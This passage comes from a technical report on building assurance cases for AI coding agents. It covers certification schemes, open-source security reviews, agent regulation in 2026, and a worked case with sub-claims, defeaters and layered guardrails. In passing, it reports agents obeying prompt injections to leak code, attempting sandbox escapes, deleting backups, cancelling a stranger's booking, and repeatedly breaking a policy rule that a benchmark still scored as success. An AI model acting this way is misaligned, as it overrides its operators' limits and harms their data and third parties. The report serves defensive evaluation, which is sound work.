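According to Sensiba, the organisation fixes the weaknesses that the tests reveal before it gets the certificate. This improves the agent, but if the final test reuses the same prompts, a pass shows only that the organisation fixed those cases. AgentTrust's results had the same problem.

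AIUC owns the standard, helps customers find and close gaps, and issues the certificate. A separate auditor evaluates the evidence and writes the report, which reduces the conflict of interest, but AIUC still makes its money from agents that pass. Common Criteria has a milder form of this conflict, because the developer pays the laboratory but a public body issues the certificate.

The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies in its public registry of cloud providers display an AIUC-1 trustmark next to their entry. A customer could easily assume the mark covers everything the company sells. To find out what it covers, the customer needs the agent's name, its model version, its list of tools and the data it could reach during the tests. If the customer connects the agent to a private repository that was not included in the tests, the certificate gives little evidence about leaks from that repository.

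### Reviews by open-source foundations

CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenShell, offers lighter reviews for projects that can't afford a certificate or change too fast for one. The reviews have two stages and can be followed by a full audit.

Developers write the self-assessment alone. It covers the project's goals, isolated parts, critical security functions and process for handling reports of flaws. The template in CNCF TAG Security's *Self-assessment* suits projects in the foundation's entry tier, where OpenShell is now. It states that the document is neither a security audit nor an independent attestation.

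One heading is for "non-goals", which are protections that a reasonable reader might expect but the project does not try to provide. For OpenShell, one entry might be that the sandbox does not prevent an agent from publishing secrets through a permitted service. That would be more useful to operators than another list of features.

In a joint assessment, outside reviewers and the developers examine a project's design together. CNCF TAG Security's *Joint-assessment Outline* puts most of the burden on the project to demonstrate its security in terms the wider community can follow. It covers what an attacker can probably do, which default settings carry risks and how much security remains after a successful attack. Its sample threat table distinguishes attacks that fail outright from those that succeed once someone has escaped from a container, which matters a great deal for OpenShell on Docker.

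Reviewers may also try the software, but only if someone with the right skills is available. The outline says this hands-on work does not guarantee security, and its wording for a review that finds nothing is that the result "does not indicate that none exist". Projects need a joint assessment during incubation, the foundation's second tier, and prepare for an audit as they approach graduation.

A joint assessment is weaker evidence than a Common Criteria evaluation because it doesn't require anyone to run a defined set of tests. But it has two advantages for a young project. Reviewers can examine the current design instead of one from two years ago, and the public can read their reasoning.

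### Rules for agents in December 2026

Very little of the official material on agents is binding. Several recent US documents use "super intelligence" (SI) for ordinary AI systems because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with it.

The most directly relevant US project is unfinished. Federal agencies choose security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue when they authorise a system, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. So far, NIST has published a concept paper, in August 2025, and a discussion draft of an annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay, in January 2026. The agent overlays are still proposals, so vendors can't yet comply with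 them.

NIST's other work on agents is at a similar stage:

- NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from February, aims at voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research, including security evaluations that would let consumers compare agents.
- Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, contributes to a series of NIST blog posts on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation.
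- In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. It is open for comment until 18 December.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is complete but voluntary. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and some may also suit organisations that deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations where possible, routing any network access that agents require through a monitored gateway, and having people and AI systems test the controls before use. They also tell organisations to expect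 agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

This guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed, and the agencies count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed. A company that adopts the guidance could therefore truthfully report no control incidents in a year when prompt injections in strangers' bug reports repeatedly led its agent to leak code. It would have to count those leaks separately, as ordinary security incidents.

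The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, though it was not written for agents. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers of most digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. It places hypervisors and container runtimes in a class of products that normally need an outside assessment, although makers of open-source products can assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation. A commercial agent sandbox might well belong to this class, depending on how it isolates the agent.

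The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, regulates AI systems mainly according to how they are used. An agent that screens job applicants faces strict requirements, while one that sorts bug reports mostly does not. High-risk systems that meet harmonised European standards are presumed to comply. Those standards were behind schedule in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

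In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, including hijacked goals and misused tools. Developers can use it as a checklist, but it sets no pass mark, so a claim that a product "complies with OWASP" means only that somebody has considered the list.

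## Assembling the evidence for production use

An organisation has to decide from the evidence it has whether a particular agent, with its owner's policies and credentials, is ready for production, because no certificate or checklist settles the question. It can organise that decision with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Safety engineers call their version a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the UK's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare organisations, among others, have since adopted it.

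A claim states what is supposed to be true of the system. Evidence is a test result, a proof or a record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and writers leave it out most often. For example, Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Edera's trial has the same gap if someone uses it to claim that agents can't escape Edera's hypervisor, because that claim also needs a reason to think that stronger models would fail.

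A doubt that could break one of these steps is called a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater gives a reason the claim might be false, an undermining defeater gives a reason the evidence might be unreliable, and an undercutting defeater gives a reason the conclusion might not follow even from sound evidence. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) treat a case as unfinished while any defeater is unresolved. To resolve one, someone has to refute it, change the case or the system, or explicitly accept it as a minor residual risk.

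### A top claim for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to diagnose bugs that the public reports. The agent runs on OpenClaw, which the company did not write. It reads strangers' reports and a private repository, and proposes fixes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top claim identify the versions, tasks, tools, authority and acceptable risk it covers. For this agent, the claim might be:

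> For the next 90 days, nobody who can write text the agent reads can use the agent to change the company's released software, read or alter company data outside one repository, or send that repository's contents to anyone except the code host and the model provider, unless a developer approves the exact change or message.

The claim covers only this configuration:

- **Software:** named releases of OpenClaw and the model, inside OpenShell 0.1.7 with the virtual machine runtime. Web rules are in "enforce" mode, and the sandbox doesn't start if it can't apply a file rule.
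- **Data:** a fresh copy of one repository, which contains no passwords or customer records. A small program outside the sandbox copies in the bug reports.
- **Network:** the code host, the model provider and the company's own package mirror.
- **Authority:** the agent can push proposed changes but can't merge them, publish a release or post in public.
- **Assumptions:** the administrators are honest, the hypervisor works, and the model provider keeps the code confidential.

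The company also assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent's virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, makes the same assumption, regardless of why the agent turned hostile. It treats protecting the host separately from protecting everything the agent might reach over a network. The distinction is useful because, as Red Hat's trial showed, a stack can succeed at one and fail at the other.

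A vaguer claim would be easier to defend but less useful. The *Security Assurance Case* for coding-ethos, a small open-source project, claims that the project "reduces the risk of unsafe AI-agent development workflows". The document openly describes its limits, but the claim doesn't specify how much the project reduces the risk, so almost no test result could refute it.

### Eight sub-claims and what would refute them

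The top claim is too broad to test directly, so the company splits it into eight sub-claims and, before testing, writes down what results would refute each one. The thresholds below are examples for an agent with this much access. A company with more to lose should set stricter ones.

| Sub-claim | Supporting evidence | Acceptance threshold | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: an attacker with root in the agent's machine cannot reach the host or other machines | The hypervisor's certificate and patch record; a list of everything shared with the host; escape attempts by a leading model | No shared folders, and no escape in 20 long attempts | The attacker reads or changes a marker file outside the machine |
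| Mediation: every outbound connection passes through the supervisor | A replay of known actions, as in guardscope, compared with a record made outside the agent's machine | Every path on a published list is checked or blocked | A connection with no matching decision in the supervisor's log |
| Permitted channels: outsiders cannot get the code through the three allowed services | A review of every function the agent can reach there; testers who control the agent and try to send out a marker text | Complete review, and no marker text gets out | An outsider can read the marker text |
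| Credentials: the agent holds no usable secret, and its token allows only reading one repository and pushing proposals | A search of the machine; forbidden requests sent straight to the code host with the real token | No secrets found, and the code host refuses every forbidden request | A real secret in the machine, or a token that can merge or delete |
| Configuration: the running settings are the ones people reviewed | A daily comparison with the reviewed file; live requests that the policy must deny | No unexplained difference, and every such request denied | The supervisor forwards a forbidden request |
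| Updates: the company fixes serious flaws quickly or stops the agent | An inventory of versions; a record of earlier fixes | 48 hours after publication of a serious flaw | The agent runs with such a flaw after the deadline |
| Detection: the security team notices misuse | 20 staged incidents; logs that the agent cannot change | All 20 in the logs, and at least 18 alerts within 15 minutes | An incident missing from the logs, or three without a prompt alert |
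| Recovery: the company can undo any change the agent makes | A full rehearsal, with restored backups and revoked tokens | Four hours | A slower rehearsal, or a backup that the agent's token can delete |

Even if all 20 escape attempts fail, the same attacker's true success rate could be as high as about 14%. Most of the evidence that the isolation holds therefore has to come from the hypervisor's design and security record.

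For mediation, a proof would be better evidence than a replay. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving that an agent framework enforces a boundary for every typed action a model can emit, however capable the model is. But this agent has a shell, and NVIDIA points out that controls inside an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't see what a subprocess does afterwards. So a proof about OpenClaw would still need evidence about the layer below OpenClaw. That layer is fairly simple here, because OpenShell gives the virtual machine no network device and runs the supervisor on the host.

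The sub-claim about permitted channels will probably be the hardest to support. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a series of 2026 incidents and concludes that in most of them the agent used network access that somebody had granted on purpose or left open by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox. Reviewers therefore have to look at everything the code host lets an account do, including functions the agent has no reason to use. To prevent a repeat of the Claude Cowork leak, the supervisor also has to reject any credentials other than the company's own.

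Detection needs to be tested separately because logs are often incomplete. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests of two systems, the agents' internal activity was not always logged.

### Doubts that change the system

Suppose the first round of tests passes, and a reviewer then raises these doubts:

- **The package mirror fetches whatever the agent asks for.** If the mirror passes requests for unknown packages to a public registry, the requests themselves could carry data out. This rebuts the sub-claim about permitted channels. The company confirms the problem and limits the mirror to packages it already holds.
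- **The mediation test ran on OpenShell 0.1.6.** This undermines the evidence. The company repeats the test on 0.1.7 and records the doubt as refuted.
- **Pushing a proposal starts automatic tests on a server that holds release credentials.** This undercuts the argument, because all eight sub-claims could be true while the agent's code runs outside its sandbox with more authority than the agent has. The company moves those tests to a separate virtual machine without credentials, then repeats the isolation and credential tests there.

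The reviewer might also worry that a developer will approve a harmful change that looks like a fix. This doesn't defeat the top claim, which excludes approved changes, but the company could still ship the change to its customers. Testers rarely refused a dangerous command in the experiment on approval fatigue, so the company can't dismiss this as a minor residual risk. It could require a second person to review changes to build scripts and dependencies, and wait a day before each release.

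### How much a second layer adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual calculation multiplies the layers' failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, if two layers each fail with probability 0.01, an attack that has to defeat both succeeds with probability 0.0001.

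*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) adds a term for causes that defeat both layers at once:

P(both fail) = q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂

Here q is the probability of a shared failure, and q₁ and q₂ are the layers' failure probabilities when no shared failure occurs. If 10% of each layer's failures have a shared cause, q is 0.001 and the other term is only about 0.00008. The total is about 0.001, roughly ten times what it would be if the layers failed independently. A third layer with the same shared cause would hardly change the total. Reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1% would lower it to about 0.0002.

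Several shared causes are common in agent stacks:

- **One kernel.** When OpenShell runs on Docker, a kernel exploit can defeat the file rules and the supervisor together.
- **One administrator.** If the same person writes the network policy, sets the token's permissions and controls the backups, one misunderstanding or stolen password can defeat all of them.
- **One model.** A guardrail built on the agent's own model may misjudge the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial common failures.
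- **One source of information.** *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even different models can fail together if they all read the same corrupted data.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether different guardrails miss the same actions, using 560 actions that a guardrail ought to block. Two language models each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would get past both models, but 5.2% did. AgentTrust's fixed rules missed 13.4%, and the rules combined with one of the models missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing models from different companies helped little.

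Not every fixed rule makes a good second layer. The rules missed 52.9% of cloud-computing actions, which they were not written for. Adding a set of cloud rules reduced the rules' overall miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the actions that a stack of three models had missed. On another research team's collection of risky commands, the failures of rules and models were about midway between independent and fully shared. A layer's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it adds, so the company has to test the assembled stack.

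Yang also found that five conclusions depended on whether sending an action to a person counted as stopping it. The company should count it that way only if someone reliably reviews those actions. None of the attacks in the study adapted to the defences, so these percentages don't predict how often a determined attacker would succeed.

In the worked deployment, the best pair of layers may be OpenShell's rule against deleting the repository and a token that the code host won't accept for deletions. Different suppliers' software enforces them on different machines, so a kernel flaw on the agent's server would not defeat both.

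The top claim can fail if any one of the eight sub-claims is false, so they don't compensate for one another's failures in this way. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, shows that upper bounds on the probability of failure can be added without assuming independence. If each of the eight sub-claims has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 8%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found that 95% confidence in part of a case about AI and cyberattacks required 99.3% confidence in each of that part's seven components.

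A list of open doubts is usually more useful to a decision-maker than a single confidence percentage. Nobody could justify claiming, for example, 99.3% confidence that no permitted service leaks data. NASA (2016) reviewed methods for calculating confidence in arguments for such claims and found that they can give implausible results.

### Evidence in proportion to the worst harm

The amount of evidence needed depends on the worst harm the agent could credibly cause. The tiers below are this report's own synthesis, not a published standard.

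| Tier | Worst credible harm | Evidence needed before production | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disposable data | Loss of files and machines that the organisation can throw away | A reviewed configuration, live tests that forbidden connections fail, current patches, no valuable credentials | A vendor's description |
| 2. Internal systems | A leak of limited value, or an outage that the organisation can repair | Evidence for all eight sub-claims on the assembled stack, a separate kernel for the agent, adaptive attacks, a recovery rehearsal, a reviewer from outside the project | Tests of each layer alone, or a certificate for one component |
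| 3. Irreversible or safety-critical actions | Injury, ruinous payments, leaks of sensitive records, or harmful software sent to customers | Everything in tier 2, plus a simple control outside the agent's reach that blocks the harmful action, with a proof or rigorous independent assessment of that control | Any number of passed guardrail tests |

The tier depends on what the agent can reach, not on its assigned task. Cline's agent only sorted issues, but it belonged in tier 3 because it shared credentials with the release pipeline. The deployment in the worked example is in tier 2 because, although a leak of the source code can't be reversed, the company has removed secrets and customer data from the repository and judged that it could bear the loss. The same agent would be in tier 3 if the repository contained patients' records.

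Few published schemes grade evidence by potential harm. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) ranks evidence on a ladder from hand-picked demonstrations to long-term use with real users, and gives the strongest claim each level can support. This helps a company judge what its evidence shows, but not how much evidence it needs. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) comes closer to grading by harm, because it lists each capability with its risks and sends the most dangerous classes of action to a person.

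Barrett and colleagues note that standards for car and aircraft software already set the required rigour by level of risk, and that frontier AI has no equivalent. The tier 3 requirements are also consistent with *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper arguing that testing alone can't provide the assurance needed for safety-critical uses of agents. If an organisation can't build a separate control for a tier 3 action, it shouldn't let the agent take that action.

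### Limiting the loss when the probability is unknown

If a failure has probability p and costs at most L, the expected loss is at most p × L. Tests can rarely show that p is very low, especially against an attacker who adapts, but L is often much easier to limit. For example, an agent that pays small bills from a prepaid account containing £500 can't lose more than £500 before someone refills the account. A company can assume that the agent will fail and ask whether it could afford the loss.

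Anthropic also separates risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and calls the potential damage the "blast radius". It held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high. In Claude Cowork, one shared-folder setting lets the agent read and write files but not delete them.

In the worked deployment, the company has limited the loss by giving the agent one repository without secrets and no way to publish a release. The company assumes in its top claim that the model always obeys injected instructions, so it doesn't need to know how often the model actually does.

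A limit on losses also needs evidence that it works. PocketOS had backups, but the agent could delete them. The Coalition for Secure AI cites an ABC Australia report about a consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation without being asked. The user's account should have limited the agent to the user's own bookings, but the gym's service didn't enforce this. This is why the credentials test sends forbidden requests straight to the code host. Limits also add up, since a thousand agents limited to £500 each can lose £500,000 if they all make the same mistake.

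### When evidence expires

Huang defines a deployment as a model together with its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and warns that changing any of these may change what the agent does. A customer-service agent broke a rule against restoring expired phone lines in 30 of the 32 recorded runs where the rule applied. A gate that rejects such requests would make the rule hold every time, but only in the deployment that has the gate, so evidence about either version doesn't automatically apply to the other.

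| Change | Evidence that expires | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model runs the agent | Guardrail miss rates and detection drills | Repeat them with the new model |
| Attackers get a stronger model | Escape attempts and other adaptive tests | Repeat them with that model, even if the stack is unchanged |
| A new release of OpenClaw or OpenShell | The list of paths, the mediation test and the search for secrets | Repeat them before the release reaches production |
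| A policy change or a new tool | Evidence on configuration and permitted channels | Review the new access and test what it makes possible |
| A serious kernel or hypervisor flaw | Evidence on isolation, immediately | Stop affected agents until the company installs a fix |

The evidence on mediation should still hold after a change of model, because testers assume the agent is hostile whichever model it runs on. Models change often, so this is a practical advantage of controls outside the model.

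Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. While Yang was collecting data, a service used a different version of the requested model for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of them, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted by someone else can also change after a company approves it. The company should therefore log the model version for every call and stop the agent if that version is unapproved. Approving an endpoint while the agent is running also changes the policy. The 90-day limit in the top claim is a backstop for changes that nobody notices.

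### Rollout, logs and rollback

The company can automate most of the tests in the table of sub-claims and run them on every release. A release that passes goes first to a copy of the deployment with fake data and tokens, then to a few developers, then to everyone. Any result that refutes a sub-claim stops the rollout. These stages are good for finding the agent's ordinary mistakes, but a month without incidents among five developers is weak evidence of security against attackers, who may not have noticed the agent yet.

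During the pilot, the company has to check what the agent did as well as whether it finished its tasks. In Huang's data, the benchmark counted 22 of the 30 runs with forbidden restorations as successes. The company should also count distinct tasks, not repeated runs, when estimating how often the agent breaks a rule. One rule held in all 456 runs, but these covered only 114 tasks. Counting tasks raises the upper bound on the rule's violation rate from 0.66% to about 2.6%.

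Logs should record the model and policy versions and each decision by the supervisor. They should also record the content that the agent sent, to reveal leaks through permitted services.

Rollback can mean undoing the agent's work. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a design that saves the state of the environment at intervals. If it confirms an injection, it restores an earlier state and can also lower the level of tools the agent may use. Restoring a state can't recall a message the agent has already sent, and the restored copy has to be clean. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction can survive in an agent's memory or project files and load again at every start. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's life cycle so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it. Starting each task in a fresh virtual machine deals with both problems, as long as nobody copies the old memory across.

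Rollback can also mean returning to an earlier release of the stack, which may reopen a flaw that the newer one fixed. Going back to OpenShell 0.0.33, for example, would reintroduce a known sandbox escape. The company therefore needs a tested way to turn the agent off, and developers who can work without it for a few days.

### Whether assurance cases invite confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, lists confirmation bias among their main problems. Hobbs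 writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without it.

Supporters of safety cases accept much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. They answer other objections partly by saying that developers shouldn't leave the case until the end of development. Feakins and colleagues make the same complaint about safety cases for frontier AI, in which developers tend to argue that a finished system is safe because they couldn't find a problem.

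One remedy is to reward people for finding doubts. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to argue that their system is unsafe, so that the same bias makes them look for faults. The team then tries to eliminate each doubt. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders specifically to find flaws in the developer's reasoning.

These remedies are sensible, but there is little measured evidence that they work, or that assurance cases in general make systems safer. Without an assurance case, though, a manager who wants to launch an agent can read a list of security features just as selectively, and there is no written argument for anyone to challenge.

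In the example deployment, the company decided before testing which results would refute the case for production use, which makes it harder to explain away a failure. It should also pay the outside reviewers the same whatever they find, and let someone who isn't responsible for the launch make the final decision. It can test the review itself by planting a fault, such as leaving one web rule in audit mode, and checking whether the reviewers find it.
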